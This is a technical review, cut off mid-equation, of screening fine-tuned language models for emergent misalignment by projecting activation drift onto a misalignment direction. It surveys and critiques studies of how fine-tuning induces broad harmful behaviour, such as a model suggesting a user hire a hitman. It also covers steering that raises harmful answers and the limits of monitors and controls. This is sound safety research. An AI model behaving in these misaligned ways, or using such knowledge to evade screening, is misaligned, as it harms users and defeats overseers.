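# Screening fine-tuned language models by projecting their activations onto a known misalignment direction

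## What the test measures and why it might work

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on extra data, and it can make a model harmful in ways that are not evident from the extra data. Screening by projection is a proposed check for this that does not require the model to write anything. The tester runs the fine-tuned model (the derivative) and the model it started from (the base model) on the same fixed set of prompts. The tester records each model's internal state at one chosen layer, averages it over the prompts, and subtracts the base model's average from the derivative's to get the drift. The projection score is a single number that measures how far the drift extends along one direction, which is fixed beforehand from fine-tunes known to be misaligned, meaning that they give harmful or deceptive answers nobody asked for. A high score is a reason to examine the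 derivative more closely.

### Activations, drift and projection

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. An activation is the value of this vector at a given layer and token position. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, so each activation is a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

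Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices, replacing $W$ with $W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used $r = 32$. For a square matrix of width 5,120 that means training about 330,000 numbers in place of 26 million. The test works the same way after either kind of training, because the tester only has to run the two models. Both see identical tokens, so any difference in their activations at the end of a prompt comes from the change in weights. (Some authors reserve "base model" for a model that has had no instruction training at all. Here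 it means whatever model the derivative started from, usually one that already follows instructions.)

Write $h_B(x)$ and $h_D(x)$ for the activations of the base model and the derivative on prompt $x$, at the chosen layer and token position. With $n$ prompts, the drift $\Delta$ and the score $s$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_D(x_i) - h_B(x_i)\bigr), \qquad s = \frac{\Delta \cdot v}{c},$$

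where $v$ is the misalignment direction, a vector of length 1, and $c$ is a scale, for instance the length of the base model's average activation.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and $v$ is the unit vector $(0.8, 0.6)$. If a derivative's average activation has drifted by $(3, 4)$, the length of the drift is 5 and the unscaled score is $3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$, so nearly all of the drift lies along $v$. A drift of $(-3, 4)$ also has length 5, but its score is $-2.4 + 2.4 = 0$ because it is at a right angle to $v$. In general, the unscaled score is the length of the drift times the cosine of its angle with $v$. A drift of length 10 at 60 degrees to $v$ therefore scores the same as a drift of length 5 straight along $v$.

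Two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper often point in roughly similar directions, but two random directions in 5,120 dimensions almost never do. The cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014. Cosines of 0.8 or 0.9 between directions from separately trained models therefore need an explanation.

### Emergent misalignment and the judged rate

The test screens for emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data and extends beyond the subject of that data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* article that follows up their 2025 discovery. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer consisted of code with a security hole and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote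 insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, where the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it suggested that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues used controls to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for vulnerable code, say for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly harmful. The researchers conclude that the assistant's intent, as implied by the data, matters as well as the content of its answers. This complicates screening derivative models, because the same code can produce a broadly harmful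 model or a fairly ordinary one depending on the request that precedes it.

Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect by fine-tuning open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models like these, which are deliberately trained to show a known misbehavior so that others can test methods on them. They are essential here because the test needs access to activations, and OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-4o. Most of what researchers know about activations in emergent misalignment comes from small and medium-sized open models fine-tuned on these few datasets.

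Misalignment is usually measured by how often a model gives bad answers. Betley and colleagues ask the model eight free-form questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample answers to each. A second model, GPT-4o, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. Under the rule as Nadaf states it, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50, so that gibberish isn't counted as misaligned.

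Later work varies almost every part of this procedure. Haseeb and Tahir set the coherence cut-off at 70 and use a DeepSeek judge, while Nadaf uses a Qwen judge. The choice of questions matters even more. Nadaf notes that the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a wider, preregistered set of 48. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model organism had a misalignment rate of 26.8% on 168 prompts and 38.9% on a different set of nine, with the same alignment and coherence cut-offs. Rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

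Judge models' scores are noisy too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.60 between their scores and their judge model's. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment values, so the number of answers scoring below 30 depended largely on how often the judge gave one particular score.

### Why a cheaper test is attractive

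Measuring behavior this way takes a lot of computation. Haseeb and Tahir's 168-prompt evaluation, at eight answers per prompt, required 1,344 answers of up to 600 tokens from each model, and the judge then had to read them all. The projection test passes each prompt through each model once and stops before the answer begins, so it needs no judge.

The most similar published method is the monitor that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They run 115 neutral prompts through a model at intervals during fine-tuning, read the activation at the last input token of one layer, and compare it with the starting model's. They use seven directions for traits such as honesty and harmlessness, extracted from the starting model, whereas the test described here uses one direction taken from misaligned fine-tunes. They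 built the monitor because repeated behavioral evaluation is resource-intensive. They also hope that activations will be less affected than answers when a model behaves well only on the surface during evaluation, though they did not test models that deliberately hide what they do.

Before the test can save any resources, someone has to train example models, collect and judge their answers, and set the cut-off. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that this calibration takes more resources than the monitoring itself. It makes sense for an organization that expects to screen many derivatives of the same base model, but for a single derivative, sampling its answers would probably be simpler.

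### Do misaligned fine-tunes drift the same way?

The test depends on different misaligned fine-tunes shifting a model's activations in similar directions. Otherwise, a direction taken from known cases would not help find a new one. Soligo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this similarity from fine-tunes of one model on different harmful datasets. They computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tune as a difference between average activations, though there are other ways to extract a direction and the choice of method matters a good deal. According to Nadaf's account of the work, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers.

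The direction is also linked to behavior. Removing it from one model organism's activations at every layer reduced that organism's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from organisms trained on other data with other LoRA set-ups reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Removing a direction that only reflected a shared writing style would be unlikely to have this effect.

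All of those organisms started from a single released model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise describes the convergence as occurring within an architecture, and separately examines whether directions carry over between model families. This restriction is important for a theory of misalignment but matters little for the screening test, which only compares a derivative with its own base model. However, each new base model needs its own direction.

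Nadaf's own measurement is more relevant to the test because it uses the shifts that fine-tuning actually produced in the residual stream. He took the three published organisms of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (medical, financial, extreme sports), subtracted a common component from their shifts, and computed an index of how far the remaining shifts agree. The index was 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers he measured. Random LoRA adapters of matching form scored 0.11 under the same procedure. This is a fairer baseline than the 0.014 expected from pure chance, because the subtraction leaves some correlation even when the models share nothing.

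Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the model that produce the shift. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions and write the result into the residual stream. For three organisms fine-tuned from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the base model's activation at layer 23 toward the organism's misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads by this measure for each organism, and three heads were in the top five for all three organisms.

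Chance is not a plausible explanation. All the top-five heads lie in six layers that hold 96 heads between them, and if each organism's five were random picks from those 96, one would expect about 0.01 heads to appear on all three lists. A more serious worry is that Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, every one written by the medical organism. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared texts. Their follow-up experiment does not depend on the ranking alone. They replaced each organism's five selected heads with the base model's versions and let it answer freely:

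| Organism | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So the heads contribute to the behavior, though this is least clear in the medical case. The experiment used nine prompts, one base model and one training run per dataset.

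The test also works only if the drift is visible on ordinary prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning, before the model begins its answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, using only tokens before the answer. The change on training prompts resembled the change on unrelated evaluation prompts to a moderate or high degree. The resemblance was stronger where the two sets of prompts already occupied similar regions of activation space, which suggests that a badly chosen prompt set could miss part of the drift. They studied only LoRA fine-tunes, one layer at a time. Haseeb and Tahir saw a compatible effect. At the last token of the prompt, each organism's activation had a higher cosine similarity to its misalignment direction than the base model's did on all ten validation prompts, though the average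 difference was small, at 0.07 to 0.09.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared two things a model could learn from the same bad advice: to be harmful in general, or to be harmful only on that subject. The general solution reached a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbation. They obtained the narrow solution by adding a training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities departs from another. If the general solution is easier to reach, different datasets will tend to lead to it, which would help explain why separate fine-tunes agree.

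Nadaf attributes this to structure that exists before any fine-tuning. From the original Qwen model, he extracted a small set of directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one saying the same words. Adding them to that model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tune cut the rate from 27.7% to zero, but also eliminated the narrow bad-advice behavior that the training was supposed to teach. On this view, the organisms agree because fine-tuning acts on the same existing structure in each of them.

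Li and colleagues dispute that there is one common direction. They extracted directions from models fine-tuned on a wider range of data and found that the directions agreed only when the data had similar formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Format alone accounted for part of the gap. In a Qwen model, the directions from the medical data and from the same content rewritten as code had a cosine similarity of 0.46. More worryingly, removing the medical direction from the model fine-tuned on medical data lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

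These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The model organisms in Nadaf and in Haseeb and Tahir were all trained on the same three advice datasets, and Li and colleagues also find high agreement among advice datasets. The evidence supports a direction shared by fine-tunes of one base model on harmful advice or chat. A test built on that direction has a reasonable chance of detecting a derivative trained on a new kind of bad advice, but it may have very little chance of detecting one trained on insecure code, the case that started this research.

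None of these comparisons shows how harmless fine-tunes behave. If any training on short question-and-answer text pushed the activations the same way, misaligned derivatives would agree with each other just as closely, and the test would flag harmless fine-tunes too. Nadaf's baseline of 0.11 cannot rule this out, because his random adapters were not trained on any data. There is some reason for concern, because in two of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied closely, fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems moved the seven trait scores in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though not as far.

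## Obtaining the misalignment direction

Published methods all start from the difference between two sets of activations. Anything besides misalignment that differs between the sets also ends up in the direction. The tester therefore has to choose the sets carefully, because a direction that any fine-tuning would produce is useless for screening.

### Misaligned fine-tune minus base model

The most direct method uses the drift of a fine-tune $M$ that the tester already knows to be misaligned:

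$$v_{\text{tune}} \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_M(x_i) - h_B(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after scaling to length 1". The test later applies the same subtraction to each derivative, so this direction describes the same kind of change as the drift the tester will project onto it.

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also differs from its base model in ways unrelated to harm. It has trained on thousands of medical conversations and picked up the length and format of the training answers, and the subtraction keeps these differences too.

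Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built such vectors from Qwen3.5-27B and a fine-tune of it on insecure code. They ran both models on the 6,000 coding requests from the training data, leaving out the answers. They averaged the difference over the tokens of each request and then over requests, so that long requests did not count for more. To find out whether the result had anything to do with harm, they used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They added three times the vector to the base model at four middle layers, while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. The share of coherent harmful answers rose from zero to 23.3% on StrongREJECT and 35.3% on HEx-PHI, two sets of about 300 harmful requests each. The insecure-code fine-tune itself scored 19.8% and 28.7%. (Both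 sets measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is related to emergent misalignment but is not the same thing.)

Cao and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a fine-tune on secure code, and the resulting vector produced no harmful answers. This suggests that the insecure-code vector contains something specific to the bad data, but they used both vectors at their raw length. If training on secure code moves activations less, the secure-code vector is shorter, and a short vector can fail to produce harmful answers even if it points in a harmful direction. In a separate experiment on layers 0 to 15, the insecure-code vector itself produced 0.3% harmful answers at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. The secure-code fine-tune also gave harmful answers to 9.9% and 15.0% of the requests, so the training had weakened its refusals in some way that its average change in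 activations did not reproduce.

### Misaligned minus aligned answers

A comparison inside one model avoids the generic effects of fine-tuning. The tester collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned ($y_i^m$) and one aligned ($y_i^a$), and has a single model read both:

$$v_{\text{ans}} \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\bar h(x_i, y_i^m) - \bar h(x_i, y_i^a)\bigr),$$

where $\bar h$ is the activation averaged over the tokens of the answer. The weights are the same on both sides, so the effects of training cancel. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so much of the topic cancels too.

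Haseeb and Tahir used $N = 50$ pairs and kept another 19 for validation and testing. Their direction also includes every other textual difference between the bad answers and the good ones. For example, reckless advice might contain fewer caveats, sound more confident or mention different treatments. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may encode content or style, so they use it to trace the origin of the shift rather than as a direct measure of misalignment.

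This direction is also harder to use for screening because it describes a model in the middle of a harmful answer, while the test uses activations from before the model starts answering. This mismatch may be one reason the model organisms' cosine similarity to their directions rose by less than 0.1 at the last prompt token.

Haseeb and Tahir also steered with their directions at layer 23. Misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 for the medical organism, from 7 to 10 out of 20 for the financial one, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 for extreme sports. With samples this small, only the extreme sports increase is clearly larger than chance would produce.

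### Contrasting descriptions of the speaker

A tester can also obtain a direction from the base model alone, before fine-tuning. The tester describes the speaker in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), once as harmful and once as responsible, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. However, if the model writes its own answer each time, the two answers differ in content and style, as in the previous method.

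Nadaf removes that difference by keeping the answer fixed. The untouched Qwen model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads this same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt that describes a carefully cautious one. For description pair $p$ and layer $\ell$, the difference is

$$\delta_{p,\ell} = \bar h_\ell(s_p^{+}, x_p, y_p) - \bar h_\ell(s_p^{-}, x_p, y_p),$$

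where $s_p^{+}$ and $s_p^{-}$ are the reckless and cautious system prompts, and $\bar h_\ell$ averages over the answer $y_p$. An automatic check confirms that the answer tokens are identical in both readings. The difference therefore can't come from what the answer says, only from what the model has read about its author.

Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). With 24 layers, this gave 288 differences per domain, which he reduced to a four-dimensional subspace that accounts for most of them. A projection test needs a single vector, and the average of the differences is the obvious candidate.

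The four subspaces overlap by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. Nadaf found that subspaces built from contrasts in writing style overlap even more, at 0.80, since a formal tone looks much the same in medicine as in code. Agreement across domains therefore cannot establish that a direction concerns "reckless character". Comparing the shared subspaces is more informative. About 18% of the shared reckless-versus-cautious subspace lies inside the shared style subspace, and about 10% lies inside the one for topic, so the stylistic component is fairly small.

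This method also picks up differences in wording, and sometimes in length, between the two system prompts. More importantly, a model can represent a description of a reckless writer without being any more likely to behave like one. The evidence linking the direction to behavior comes from Nadaf's steering and removal experiments. Misalignment rose steadily with steering strength, while a random vector of the same length produced none at any strength. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions during fine-tuning left misalignment almost the same as with no removal.

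Removing the reckless-versus-cautious subspace from an organism that had already finished training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, much less than removing it throughout training. Either the finished organism also expresses its misalignment by other routes, or removal at that stage is a weaker operation. Nadaf leaves this open. The subspace's ability to induce misalignment therefore doesn't show that misaligned fine-tunes drift mainly along it. Testers still need to check this by projecting the drift of known organisms onto the subspace.

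### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i(h)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A tester can then take $v = d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$ for a feature that appears related to misalignment.

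Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained a misalignment direction using an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity increased. They averaged this increase over nine fine-tunes on obviously wrong answers in different subjects to get one stable ranking. They then steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidate features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. The feature that caused the most misalignment was tenth in the ranking. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

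Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, probably because some of the training answers were cartoonishly bad. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a "sarcasm in fiction" feature, while models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. So features can also reflect how the training answers were bad. The dictionary is also limited in what it can express. Wang and colleagues expected the dictionary to work because their fine-tuning was brief and the model's representations stayed much the same, but they warn that longer training might require other tools.

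Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the approach to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned fine-tune with an aligned fine-tune from the same domain, where Wang and colleagues had compared it with the original model:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}},$$

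where $Z_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$ over the same 44 prompts. Even so, most of the 200 features that increased the most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or particular tokens. The researchers read the descriptions and selected about 30 candidates per model by hand, and about 20% of these could induce misalignment. In the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report the comparison, selected features reached average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, against 0.2% or less for features picked at random from the same top 200.

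They also found that how much a feature increased did not predict how much misalignment it caused. This is a reason for caution in using the plain difference between a fine-tune and its base model as the misalignment direction, because the largest parts of that difference dominate the direction and may not be the parts connected with harm.

### Removing topic and generic effects

Suppose that the drift of an organism trained on subject $k$ is roughly a sum of three parts,

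$$\Delta_k \approx m + t_k + g,$$

where $m$ is the misalignment the organisms share, $t_k$ comes from the subject and $g$ from fine-tuning as such. Averaging over $K$ organisms leaves $m$ and $g$ untouched but shrinks the subject part. If the $t_k$ have equal length and lie at right angles to one another, their average is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. Three organisms reduce it to 58% of its length and nine reduce it to a third. Subtracting the drift of a benign control trained on the same subject should remove $t_k$ and $g$ together.

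In an invented example, five axes stand for misalignment, medicine, finance, law and generic fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice produces the drift (3, 4, 0, 0, 2), training on bad financial advice produces (3, 0, 4, 0, 2), and training on good medical advice produces (0, 4, 0, 0, 2). The tester then screens two derivatives. One was trained on good medical advice, and the other was trained on bad legal advice and has the drift (3, 0, 0, 4, 2).

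| How the tester obtains the direction | Score, good medical advice | Score, bad legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice minus base | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Average of bad medical and bad financial, minus base | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Bad medical advice minus good medical advice | 0 | 3.0 |

With the plain medical direction, the harmless derivative scores higher than the misaligned one. Averaging over two subjects makes the misaligned derivative score only slightly higher, while using the benign control separates the two completely.

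In real models, bad answers contradict what the base model would have said, so training on them may well change the model more than training on good answers does. The subtraction would then leave some topic and generic drift behind. Averaging also preserves anything else the organisms have in common. If all of them learned from short advice answers, the direction will partly represent that format. Including organisms trained on other formats would help, but their directions may be almost at a right angle to the first ones, like the medical and insecure-code directions of Li and colleagues. The average of two such directions has a cosine of only about 0.7 with each, so keeping them separate may be better than averaging them.

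For a test that measures drift, the most sensible starting point is to combine both corrections:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\Delta_k - \Delta_k^{\text{benign}}\bigr),$$

computed at the same layer and token position as the screen. The within-model methods are useful as cross-checks, since they are not exposed to the generic effects of fine-tuning.

### Syed's test on four small models

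*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, by Abdul Rafay Syed (June 2026), recommends the uncorrected method for auditing third-party fine-tunes before deployment. Syed fine-tuned four instruction-following models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on about 6,000 insecure-code examples, using rank-16 LoRA for one pass over the data. For each model, Syed ran the base model and the fine-tune on 115 prompts, averaged each one's activations at the last prompt token, and took the difference between the two averages. The resulting direction separated "aligned" from "misaligned" activations with 99.6% accuracy at the final layer of every model.

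However, Syed measured this separation on the same 115 prompts that produced the direction. On those prompts the gap between the two averages, measured along the direction, is

$$\Delta \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} = \lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

which is positive whenever the fine-tune has moved at all. The direction can't point the wrong way. In this case new prompts would probably give similar results, because the reported effect sizes (the gap divided by the spread between prompts) are enormous, from 18.6 for Llama to 614.4 for Gemma.

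A bigger problem is that every activation from the base model was labeled aligned and every activation from the fine-tune was labeled misaligned, whatever the model went on to write. Gemma's fine-tune showed the unwanted behavior on only 43 of the 115 prompts, yet all 115 of its activations were labeled misaligned. The 99.6% therefore measures how easily one can tell a fine-tuned model from its base model, which could be just as easy for a harmless fine-tune.

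Syed tried to rule this out with a control, training a further Qwen adapter on secure code with identical settings, and reports that its direction had 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. By the equation above, this means that the average activation did not move, or moved by less than a twentieth of the spread between prompts. It is hard to see how that could happen, because Syed's learning rate was ten times the one used by Cao and colleagues, whose secure-code fine-tune changed enough to comply with many requests that the base model refused. Other studies also find that harmless fine-tuning moves activations.

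Syed does not explain the figure. The secure-code adapter may not have been active when Syed recorded the activations. A LoRA adapter normally makes no change to the model before training, so a model with an untrained or unloaded adapter is identical to its base model and would produce exactly these numbers. Reporting the length of the secure-code drift would settle whether this guess is right. Until someone reports that length and repeats the control in the other three models, the result does not show that the direction distinguishes insecure from secure training.

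The steering evidence is better. Syed subtracted the direction from each fine-tuned model's activation at the last prompt token, at three strengths, and counted the answers that contained code. Each base model produced code in 4 of 115 answers.

| Model | Fine-tune, answers with code | After subtracting the direction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 | 51 |
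| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 | 21 |

Syed compared each reduction with the effect of three other vectors of equal length: a random one, one at a right angle to the direction, and one from the wrong layer. The direction passed if every control achieved less than half of the direction's reduction. It passed on Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Gemma was borderline, because the random control failed the criterion with one seed and met it with three others. Gemma's reduction is also the least secure because generating the answers again, without steering, changed the counts by as many as 11.

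The direction also worked on 12 prompts that were not used to extract it, about subjects such as deception and power-seeking. Steering lowered the number of answers with code from 9 to 3 in Qwen, 7 to 1 in Llama, 5 to 1 in Gemma and 3 to 0 in Ministral. Adding the direction to the base models changed only Qwen, which went from 4 answers with code to 14.

Where Syed intervened may explain this pattern. In a transformer, later tokens draw on earlier positions through the inputs to each layer, so changing the final layer's output at the last prompt token can directly affect only the first token of the answer. The change affects the rest of the answer only through that first token. The direction may therefore do little more than influence whether an answer starts like code.

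Syed counted only code. The classifier uses text patterns to detect code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming. It made no errors on 60 hand-labeled answers, but no judge rated whether the answers were harmful. Fifteen of the supposedly non-coding prompts were coding prompts, where code may be exactly what the user wants. Wang and colleagues do not classify a tendency to produce code as misalignment. Cao and colleagues measured harmfulness and unnecessary code separately and found that one can rise while the other falls. On StrongREJECT, their steered model gave more harmful answers than the insecure-code fine-tune, but its answers scored 11 out of 100 for unnecessary code, compared with 40 for the fine-tune's.

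Syed also tried directions from other model families, translated by a linear fit between the two activation spaces. Six of the twelve translated directions reduced the code count by 13 to 46 answers, but in each case at least one control had at least half the effect. In Qwen, random vectors as long as its own direction had little effect, but random vectors as long as the direction translated from Gemma had at least half the effect of that direction, presumably because they were longer than the first set. Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction can stop a model from writing code, so the controls must have the same length as the direction being tested.

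### Checks before use

A tester should extract the direction on one set of prompts and compute scores on another. The model organism's own drift is certain to score positively on the prompts used for extraction, so only scores on new prompts are informative.

The test organisms should also be new. The tester can leave out one subject completely, build the direction from the others, and see whether the omitted organism still scores high. Syed could not do this because each model family had only one insecure-code fine-tune, which both supplied the direction and served as the only misaligned test case. The results therefore do not support the paper's claim that they bound the false negative rate for similar fine-tunes.

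Benign controls should match the organisms in answer format, LoRA rank, learning rate and number of training steps. At least some should not be used to construct the direction. Subtracting a control's drift from the direction automatically lowers that control's score, so its low score is not evidence that other harmless fine-tunes will score low.

Finally, the tester should add the direction to the base model at several strengths and have a judge rate the answers for both harm and coherence. Harm ratings alone can mislead. At strength 5, Cao and colleagues' steered model gave no coherent harmful answers, but only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent. For comparison, the tester should also add several random vectors of equal length at the same layers and tokens, because Gemma's result depended on which random vector Syed drew.

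Even a random vector of the same length as the misalignment direction is a weak control, because most of it lies along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary. Vetter and colleagues used a stricter control, sampling from features that fine-tuning had shifted. Another option is the shift in activations from a benign fine-tune, rescaled to the same length. This would also resolve the doubt about Cao and colleagues' secure-code vector.

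A direction's steering effect and its detection performance can differ, as they did for the features in Vetter and colleagues' work. A direction that induces harm is useless for screening if it gives low scores to model organisms that were not used to derive it. If it gives them high scores but steering with it has no harmful effect, it may be tracking a format that the training sets share, and it could miss a misaligned derivative trained on different data.

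## Choosing the layer and computing the score

The tester can read the residual stream after any layer, and the drift differs between layers. The best layer for screening is the one where misaligned fine-tunes move much further along the direction than harmless ones. None of the three published rules for choosing a layer measures exactly this difference.

### Three published rules

Syed computed a direction at every layer and kept the layer where it best separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the base model's. In all four models this was the final layer. This is expected, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the effects of fine-tuning accumulate. The accuracy is also too close to 100% to rank layers well. With 115 prompts and two models there are 230 activations, so 99.6% accuracy means one error, and another layer could do better only by making none. The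 rule also favors a layer where any kind of fine-tuning is easy to detect. For screening, it would be better to choose the layer that best separates misaligned fine-tunes from benign controls.

Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer where steering changed the answers most without making them incoherent. At each candidate layer, they took 20 new prompts per trait and generated answers without steering, with the trait direction added, and with it subtracted. They tried four steering strengths, measured relative to the average activation length at that layer, and kept the largest at which at least 90% of answers were coherent at every candidate layer. GPT-5-mini then compared pairs of answers that weren't labeled by steering condition. Each comparison scored 1 for the expected result, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 for a reversal or an incoherent answer.

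Layer 14 scored highest in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these results were very close, such as Mistral's scores of 0.521 at layer 14 and 0.520 at layer 20. In Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 14 scored slightly higher than layer 16 (0.589 against 0.561), but the researchers chose layer 16 because more of its answers were coherent.

They later rebuilt their monitor at four candidate layers per model and compared the versions' AUROC on held-out datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned checkpoint scores above a randomly chosen safe one. The layer they had already chosen performed best in all four models. AUROC varied across layers by only 0.013 in LLaMA and 0.009 in Gemma, but by more in Mistral and Qwen. This is the best evidence for any of the three rules because it tests detection directly, although the monitor combined seven trait directions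 instead of using a single projection.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the layer with the largest consistent shift toward the direction. They scanned all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ten validation prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between the organism's activation and that layer's misalignment direction, then subtracted the base model's cosine similarity. The averages for five of the layers were:

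| Organism | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.0560 | 0.0710 | 0.0761 | 0.0564 | 0.0331 |
| Finance | 0.0409 | 0.0724 | 0.0867 | 0.0632 | 0.0409 |
| Extreme sports | 0.0278 | 0.0606 | 0.0731 | 0.0709 | 0.0656 |

Layer 23 had the largest shift of all 36 layers for the medical and finance organisms. For extreme sports, the largest shift was 0.0732 at layer 35, only 0.0001 more than at layer 23, and ten prompts are too few to establish a difference that small. Layer 35 is the final layer, since the numbering starts at zero, and is the one Syed's rule selects. Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three organisms because they wanted an intermediate layer and because activations there shifted toward the direction on all ten prompts in every organism. They also checked that steering at layer 23 increased misalignment, but they did not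 look for the layer where steering worked best.

A screener also has to use the same layer for every derivative, since nobody knows beforehand what kind of bad data, if any, a derivative has seen. Judging by the scan, a slightly wrong choice can greatly reduce the measured shift. The finance organism's shift at layers 20 and 27 is less than half its shift at layer 23, while the extreme sports organism's shift falls by only a tenth between layers 23 and 27.

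The scan covered only misaligned organisms, so layer 23 might simply be where any fine-tuning on short advice has the largest effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, come closer to what a screener needs. They base their choice of a band of late layers on a layer-by-layer profile of specificity. A tester with several organisms and benign controls could compute, for each layer $\ell$,

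$$d_\ell = \frac{\bar p_\ell^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar p_\ell^{\,\text{benign}}}{\sigma_\ell^{\,\text{benign}}},$$

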